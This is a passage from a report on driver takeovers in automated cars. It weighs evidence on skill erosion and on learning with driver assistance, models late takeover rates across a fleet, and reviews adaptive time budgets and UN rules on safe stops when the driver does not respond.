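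Pipkorn and colleagues found much smaller aftereffects than earlier simulator experiments, in which accelerations after automation were up to three times those in manual driving. In those experiments, the hazard appeared at the same time as the takeover request. Drivers had to find the wheel and pedals as the hazard approached, so their driving looked worse partly because they started responding late.

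Automation can also change how closely people follow other cars. In a German simulator experiment, 19 people followed a car manually for 12 km, then joined an automated convoy for 33 km. The convoy travelled at 100 km/h with eight metres, or 0.3 seconds, between cars. When they drove manually again, their average gap was 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds before the convoy. The difference is about 17 metres at 100 km/h.

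The gap then widened again, and after about 10 km, or six minutes, it had returned to its size just before the convoy. A comparison group of 22 people who drove manually throughout did not start following more closely, so time at the wheel does not explain the change. The convoy drivers also wandered more within their lane afterwards, but so did the comparison group, so automation was probably not the cause.

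After 20 minutes at a gap of eight metres, drivers may see a normal distance as larger than it is, or may conclude that short gaps are safe. Either effect would be dangerous for the first few minutes after a handover, but a driver who recovers in six minutes has not lost a skill. The eight-metre gap was also much shorter than today's cars normally keep. Repeated use might eventually make the change last, but one session is not enough to test that.

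### What drivers say about their own skill

The evidence on long-term skill erosion comes mostly from drivers' own reports. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) draws on telephone interviews of about an hour each with 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78. Their cars had at least three assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control, a reversing camera or a blind-spot warning. Most of the drivers had owned their car for less than two years.

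Some drivers said that their skills had declined, mainly in parking. One said his wife struggled to reverse into a space when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Another nearly hit a pole in her son's car because she had forgotten that it had no parking sensors.

A blind-spot warning may matter more for takeovers. One driver had become so used to the warning light that, even in cars without one, they tended to take the absence of a light to mean the next lane was empty. Someone with this habit might skip the shoulder check after a takeover, even though they are still able to do it. A reminder might restore the check immediately, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

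AA's *Is in-car tech making us worse drivers?* reports a much larger survey about driving standards in general. The AA, a British motoring organisation that also runs a driving school, polled 13,481 of its members in September 2025. Two-fifths said that reliance on driver assistance had worsened standards. Drivers aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to think so (51%), and those over 65 were among the least likely (36%). About a third were not "very confident" of driving without lane-keeping assistance, and 29% were not "very confident" of driving without cruise control.

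These answers cannot show that drivers have lost skill, because neither the interviews nor the poll measured anyone's driving before and after they started using the technology. The AA's question about standards also invited people to judge other drivers, whom they may see as worse than themselves. And confidence can fall without any loss of ability, for example when someone has come to like parking sensors and would feel nervous without them.

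People may also fail to notice a real loss. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) describes 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. Drivers also overrate themselves. In the experiment described in Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, those using automation felt more aware than manual drivers but reacted more slowly to hazards. Self-reports could therefore exaggerate the erosion or miss it.

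Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios acknowledge that drivers may have misremembered or given answers they thought were acceptable, and that only one person coded the interviews. The interviews are most useful for suggesting what to measure. Parking and blind-spot checks would be good places to start because drivers mentioned them without prompting.

### People who learn to drive with automation

Someone who learns to drive in an automated car may never acquire the skills that older drivers are at risk of losing. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumes thorough initial training and might not apply to pilots who receive less. One of the Australian drivers thought new drivers should learn without the systems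 first.

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how assistance affects how well people learn an unfamiliar task over about an hour. Sixty people, mostly students, used a driving simulator, where half drove laps of a racetrack and half practised parallel parking. The experiment did not measure whether people lost a skill they already had, despite the paper's subtitle, "Reducing Skill Atrophy from AI Assistance".

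Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice. During practice, a third had no help. Another third had ordinary shared control, in which the computer blended its steering and pedal inputs with the learner's, weighting its own at 80%. The rest used a new method meant to help people drive safely while still letting them learn.

The new method estimates how much better a learner would do with help than without it in each situation. If help makes little difference, the situation is probably either too easy or too hard to teach much. The computer guides the learner towards situations where help makes a large difference, then holds back some of that help:

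Help given = usual help × (1 − estimated learning value)

The learning value runs from 0 to 1, so the learner does most of the work where there is most to learn.

On the racetrack, people who practised with the new method improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control, but people who practised alone improved the most. In parking, the new method's advantage was largest, at more than sevenfold, when the car started from an unfamiliar angle. People who used the new method also had less than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone.

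The ratios may be less impressive than they sound, because people who had ordinary shared control learned so little that even a modest gain would be several times larger. Each method also had only ten learners per task. Still, the experiment shows that a person can repeatedly complete a task with a computer's help and learn little about doing it alone. A learner in a car that fully drives itself on the motorway would have even less to do.

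Learners currently have to show they can drive manually to get a licence, so they start with some skill. But experienced drivers take over better than novices, which suggests that much of the useful learning comes after the test. A new driver who passes the test as well as anyone else, but lets the car do the motorway driving from the first week, might stop improving at motorway driving.

### Whether the argument applies to ordinary drivers

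The obvious objection to Bainbridge's first premise is that most drivers still drive manually every day. Suppose a commuter makes 500 trips a year, each with 25 minutes on the motorway and 15 minutes on other roads. If the car drives itself for 90% of the motorway time, manual driving changes as follows:

| Manual driving per year | Without automation | With automation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
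| Motorway | 208 hours | 21 hours | 90% |
| Other roads | 125 hours | 125 hours | None |
| Total | 333 hours | 146 hours | 56% |

This commuter would still steer and brake for 146 hours a year, far more manual practice than a long-haul pilot gets from three or four landings a month. Basic control of the car is therefore unlikely to fade much. But nearly all the lost practice is at motorway speed, where an urgent Level 3 takeover would happen. The driver could get worse at judging the speed of a car coming up from behind, or at finding a gap in fast traffic, while ordinary steering stays the same. A system that works only in traffic jams would remove much less practice at motorway speed.

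Driving is also heavily overlearned, meaning that people keep practising it long after they can do it adequately. The pilot research suggests that overlearning protects control movements well, but it may not protect checks and judgements, which faded in pilots who had also once learned them thoroughly. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment with real cars, which concluded that even average, experienced motorists may no longer be adequate at skills they once mastered. Those drivers had presumably kept driving manually, so some skills may decline even without automation.

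For the same reason, automation cannot take away much practice at emergencies. Few people ever swerve around a wreck at 120 km/h, whether they commute manually or with automation. Bainbridge's third premise certainly applies to an urgent takeover, but the driver may lack the skill because they never learned it. If so, returning to manual commuting would not help much.

### How to measure a lasting loss

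A decisive study would start before people get their first car with motorway automation. Researchers could randomly choose half the buyers to have the feature switched off for two years, in return for a discount, and test everyone's manual driving at the start and after one and two years. They would have to test people on days when they had not used automation, so that its short-term aftereffects were not mistaken for lasting erosion.

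On a motorway, researchers could measure how steadily people steer, what gaps they accept, and whether they check the mirrors and blind spot before changing lanes. They could then use a simulator to test how soon people notice a developing hazard. These tests should begin with the person already driving, because starting with a takeover would also test how well they remember the takeover request and the controls. A separate takeover at the end would show whether any loss of driving skill makes takeovers worse.

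The study would need about 175 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups, although comparing drivers with their own starting scores would reduce that number. The cars should also record hours of manual driving on each type of road. If erosion comes from lost practice, the drivers who gave up the most manual motorway driving should show the largest decline in skill.

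The study should test newly licensed drivers separately, since their skill might fail to improve rather than decline. Anyone whose driving had declined should drive manually for a few hours and retake the tests. If their skill returned in that time, an occasional manual drive might be enough to maintain it; otherwise, they would need proper retraining.

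## Whether learning lowers risk across a fleet

Practice can make individual drivers better at taking over without making a fleet much safer, because drivers may rarely need the skill. Some argue that drivers will become safer with experience, while others argue that most will face an urgent takeover almost unprepared.

### The two arguments

The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. Practice improves takeovers.
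2. The improvement carries over to urgent takeovers.
3. It lasts until the next urgent takeover.
4. Growing trust does not cancel it.

The opposing argument is that if drivers have an urgent takeover only once in several years, most urgent takeovers will be either a driver's first or so long after the last that the driver has lost most of what they learned from it. By making takeovers rarer, better automation would then leave drivers less prepared for the failures that remain.

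| Premise | Support | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Practice improves takeovers | Strong for speed, moderate for safety | Drivers may only be expecting the next request |
| The gain reaches urgent takeovers | Weak | Routine handovers may teach drivers that there is no hurry |
| The gain lasts | Very weak | Other skills fade within months, and a one-week retest cannot rule this out for takeovers |
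| Trust does not cancel the gain | Mixed | Drivers in the six-session experiment looked away more and did not take over better |
| Most urgent takeovers are firsts or near-firsts | Moderate | The estimated rates come from old prototypes, and routine handovers may count as practice |

The hopeful argument needs all four of its premises, so it is no stronger than the third. They also affect each other's size:

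Net gain = gain from practice × share that transfers × share retained − delay from trust

Suppose practice saves 1.0 second, half of that transfers to an urgent takeover, and half of what transfers remains when the takeover comes. The driver is then 0.25 seconds faster. If growing trust has also led the driver to pick up a tablet more often, and this slows takeovers by an average of 0.4 seconds, the experienced driver is 0.15 seconds slower than a beginner. With full transfer and 90% retention, the same driver would be 0.5 seconds faster. Researchers have measured the gain from practice, but they have not measured transfer, retention or the delay from added tablet use well enough to choose between the two results.

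The opposing argument has a different weakness. It concerns the risk in each urgent takeover and ignores how many there are.

### A model of late takeovers

A simple model can combine the two. It counts overruns, which are takeovers where the driver's first input comes after the time budget has run out. Its assumptions are:

- Takeover times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most times are fairly short, and a few are very long.
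- The median is 3.2 seconds for a first urgent takeover and 2.2 seconds for a practised one. The gap matches the one-second practice effect.
- The log-scale spread, or standard deviation of the logarithms, is 0.4 for both. About two-thirds of first takeovers then last between 2.1 and 4.8 seconds.
- The time budget is 7 seconds.
- One urgent takeover makes a driver practised for good.
- The car does nothing to help a driver who is late.

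The chance of an overrun is:

Overrun chance = 1 − Φ(ln(time budget / median) / spread)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a first takeover, ln(7/3.2)/0.4 is 1.96, which gives a 2.5% chance of an overrun. For a practised takeover, the chance is 0.2%.

These illustrations are not forecasts. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis of average takeover times cannot support conclusions about how likely a crash is.

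Counting only overruns as failures misses some crashes, because a driver who first touches the wheel 0.1 seconds before reaching a wreck will also hit it. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers needed at least four seconds after their first input to keep collisions below a set rate. With that margin, the driver has to respond within the first three of the seven seconds, and the model's failure rates rise to 56% for a first takeover and 22% for a practised one. Practice then prevents 61% of failures instead of 92%.

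### Why the slowest responses matter most

In the model, practice lowers the average takeover time by 31%, from 3.5 to 2.4 seconds, and lowers overruns by 92%. Overruns fall more because they come only from the slowest takeovers, whose share shrinks much faster than the average time.

The reverse can also happen. If practised drivers had a spread of 0.6 instead of 0.4, perhaps because some now watched the road while others read, 2.7% of their takeovers would overrun. They would be late slightly more often than beginners with a spread of 0.4, even though their median was a second shorter. If an experiment reported only averages, this would look like an improvement.

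The right spread is uncertain. Liang and colleagues list means and standard deviations for 28 experimental conditions, which imply spreads of 0.26 to 0.56 if the times were lognormal. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median, which implies a spread of about 0.48. The table shows how much the spread matters with a 7-second time budget.

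| Log-scale spread | Overruns, first takeover | Overruns, practised takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.1% | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.40 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.48 | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.56 | 8.1% | 1.9% |

Practised drivers do better in every row, but the size of the risk varies greatly. The model also leaves out drivers who never respond, such as someone who has fallen asleep. If 1% of drivers in both groups did not respond, the overrun rates at a spread of 0.4 would be 3.5% for beginners and 1.2% for practised drivers. Practice would then cut overruns to about a third instead of a thirteenth, because it does not help drivers who never respond.

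### Risk per takeover and risk per year

Over five years, about 63% of urgent takeovers are a driver's first if each driver averages 0.2 a year, and 10% are if each driver averages two a year. Weighting the two overrun rates by these shares gives the overall risk. At 0.2 a year, for example:

0.63 × 2.5% + 0.37 × 0.2% ≈ 1.7% of urgent takeovers

Multiplying by the number of urgent takeovers gives a yearly risk of about 0.33% per driver, or 3.3 overruns per 1,000 drivers. The next table adds other rates and compares them with a fleet in which nobody learns.

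| Urgent takeovers per driver per year | Overruns per urgent takeover | Overruns per 1,000 drivers per year | The same if nobody learned | Reduction from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.2 | 12.6 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 8.5 | 50 | 83% |

Both arguments are partly right. Each urgent takeover is more dangerous when such takeovers are rare. A driver who has 0.2 a year is about four times as likely to overrun in each one as a driver who has two a year. But the first driver has only a tenth as many, so that driver's yearly risk is 0.33%, compared with 0.85% for the second.

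Learning lowers risk across the fleet, but less so as urgent takeovers become rarer. It prevents most overruns when drivers face two urgent takeovers a year, but only about one in nine when they face one every 20 years. A manufacturer that relied on experience to keep its customers safe would therefore get less protection from it as its cars improved and required fewer urgent takeovers.

Rare use of the system has a similar effect. 快科技 reports that Mercedes's customers seldom switch it on. Such owners would have few urgent takeovers but would also get little practice from routine handovers.

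### When forgetting or trust reverses the result

If urgent takeovers become ten times rarer, the yearly risk rises only if each one becomes more than ten times as dangerous. In the five-year model, forgetting alone does not make them that dangerous. Drivers with 0.2 urgent takeovers a year would have 5.0 overruns per 1,000 drivers a year even if they forgot everything between takeovers, compared with 8.5 for drivers with two takeovers a year.

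The result can change in an older fleet where every driver has already had a first urgent takeover. If drivers with two urgent takeovers a year kept all their skill, they would have 3.8 overruns per 1,000 drivers a year. If drivers with 0.2 a year forgot everything, they would have 5.0, so the car with fewer urgent takeovers would produce more overruns.

This reversal happens only if drivers keep almost all of their takeover skill for six months but lose it all within five years. If the skill instead faded at the steady rate estimated for speed in other skills, with half the gain lost in 13 months, drivers with two takeovers a year would lose about 23% of their gain between takeovers. They would then have about 8.2 overruns per 1,000 drivers a year, and rarer takeovers would again mean fewer overruns in total.

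Trust could reverse the result more easily. Suppose that drivers with 0.2 urgent takeovers a year forget everything and also become more absorbed in other activities because the car so rarely needs them. If this absorption raises their median takeover time from 3.2 to 3.6 seconds, they have 9.6 overruns per 1,000 drivers a year, more than the 8.5 in the original model for drivers with two urgent takeovers a year. The rise in hand-occupying tasks during the six-session experiment would be expected to cause this 0.4-second delay. If drivers forgot nothing, the delay would have to be about 0.6 seconds to reverse the result.

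A few drivers who stopped responding would have the same effect. If reliable automation led 3% of drivers to sleep through an urgent request, then at 0.2 requests a year, overruns would rise to 9.2 per 1,000 drivers, even if the other 97% kept everything they had learned. A camera that detects sleep might therefore prevent more overruns than further practice would.

### Giving drivers more time

Designing systems to give drivers more time to take over could replace some of this learning. If a beginner has 15 seconds instead of seven and responds just as fast, the chance of an overrun falls from 2.5% to less than 0.01%.

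Drivers given more time usually take over more slowly, by 1.35 seconds on average in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. Even after adding the full 1.35 seconds to the beginner's median, a beginner with 15 seconds would be late in 0.14% of takeovers, about as rarely as a practised driver with seven seconds.

Response times may also stop growing once the time budget is long enough. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h in which takeovers took an average of 2.98 seconds with a 7-second budget, 3.47 seconds with 11 and 3.08 seconds with 15. Beginners' median response time would have to reach 6.9 seconds to cancel the whole benefit of a 15-second budget. People who see a long countdown may well take that long, but they can also see how much time remains.

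Detecting the hazard early enough is harder. At 120 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in 15 seconds. It can find a motorway exit that far ahead on its map, but its sensors may not detect a wreck beyond a bend. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, so that a car could be warned of a hazard before it comes into view.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

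An adaptive time budget gives more time to drivers who are likely to need it. The car predicts the takeover time and adds a buffer for the manoeuvre. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how long that buffer should be. The 57 drivers in the simulator experiment on spare capacity also used a slider after each of their nine takeovers to show how much more or less time than seven seconds they would have liked.

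Drivers were most satisfied and felt least at risk when they had five to six seconds left after their first input. Most wanted a time budget longer than seven seconds. The resulting rule is:

- If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

This rule's average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of the fixed 7-second budget. But a fixed budget of 8.5 seconds might have done as well, since drivers mostly wanted more time. The rule also has an odd drop in the middle, where a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

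In the overrun model, the rule would give beginners and practised drivers almost the same total time. A beginner with a predicted time of 3.2 seconds would get 8.50 seconds, and a practised driver with a predicted time of 2.2 seconds would get 8.55. Overruns would fall to 0.7% for beginners and 0.03% for practised drivers because both groups would have more time, rather than because the car had adapted to either.

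Nobody in the experiment experienced an adapted time budget. Nobody crashed either, but that is weak evidence about rare overruns, because the model predicts about one overrun across 513 practised takeovers, with a 38% chance of none.

An adaptive system that compensated for inexperience would need a record of whether a driver had ever had an urgent takeover, and how recently. The car could keep this record for its owner, but it would have none for someone who borrowed it. The system would also have to predict how much slower an inexperienced driver would be, which is difficult because each driver has only one first takeover to learn from.

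The approach also suits the situations that are already easiest. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) applies it to planned takeovers, such as at the end of an automated stretch of motorway, where the limit is known well in advance. The paper excludes sudden hazards, such as an obstacle entering the lane, because they leave too little time to adjust and need an automatic response.

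### Stopping when nobody responds

A car that can stop safely by itself does not need every driver to respond. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an automated lane-keeping system must keep driving after it issues a takeover request and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop with a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally starts at least ten seconds after the request.

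For a planned event such as an exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The regulation therefore sets a minimum time budget indirectly. If the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, the distance it needs corresponds to:

Minimum time budget = 10 + speed / 8

The speed is in metres per second and the result in seconds. The minimum is 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h and 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h. In the model, fewer than one beginner in 1,000 would overrun at either speed, and their cars would have stopped instead of crashing.

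The regulation would also change the outcome in the BMW simulator, where drivers approached a wreck about 230 metres ahead at 120 km/h. It requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. Braking at 4 m/s² from that speed takes about 139 metres, so the car could wait 2.8 seconds for the driver and then stop by itself. The overrun model assumes that the car does not brake for a late driver, so it overstates the danger in a car that meets the regulation.

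Stopping can also be dangerous. The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, but that may be its own lane if it cannot get to the hard shoulder. Systems that work above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which makes a stop in fast traffic less likely. Stopping in a lane is almost certainly safer than hitting a wreck, but it might not be safer than continuing slowly past faded lane markings with fast traffic behind.

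Drivers might also ignore takeover requests because they expect the car to stop itself. The regulation discourages this by keeping the system off after such a stop until the driver restarts the car. It also requires the car to check that the driver is available. If the car has detected fewer than two signs of this in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it must warn the driver and issue a takeover request within another 15 seconds. This could detect a sleeping driver before an urgent takeover is needed.

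Other rules take the same approach. In Britain, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), part of the Automated Vehicles Act, obliges the government to require enough time for a handover and a safe response if the person does not take control. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, systems that rely on a person as a fallback must check that the person is ready before handing over control and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

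A safe stop helps when the driver does nothing, but it cannot replace every part of a driver's skill. A beginner who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane has responded in time, and the car may already have handed over control. The UN regulation reduces this danger by requiring the car to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or a mirror, but a driver can do this and still miss a car in the blind spot.

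### Failures that leave no time

Some hazards develop too fast for any takeover. When another vehicle cuts in, the UN regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if the cut-in was visible early enough and the time to collision exceeds:

Speed difference / 12 + 0.35

If another vehicle is travelling 40 km/h slower than the car, the car must avoid a collision that is as little as 1.3 seconds away. Even a practised driver could not put down a book and respond in that time, so learning makes no difference here and the car has to act alone.

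Serious faults are harder to plan for. Under the United Nations rules, a car can begin its safe stop at once if its power supply or brakes fail, but it may no longer be able to meet the usual requirements. The driver may then have to take over immediately or deal with a car that cannot stop normally. SAE expects the driver to respond to an obvious failure such as a tyre blow-out, but the Scottish Law Commission concluded that drivers should not be required to respond without a request.

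Level 2 cars do not guarantee drivers a time budget for taking over. The UN regulation on driver assistance, published by EUR-Lex, states that such a system may fail to recognise some conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times. In the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the council's Frank Mütze objects to asking people to supervise a car for long periods and then "intervene in a split second".

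This problem may be growing. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that driver assistance is taking on more tasks, so more drivers may have a car that handles nearly everything but is not guaranteed to warn them when it can't handle a situation.

Design can help least with silent failures, because the car must detect a problem before it can give the driver a longer time budget or stop safely. A car that mistakes a wrong lane marking for the right one will not request a takeover or stop. Drivers could reduce this risk by learning to notice such errors, but answering takeover requests gives them no practice at that.
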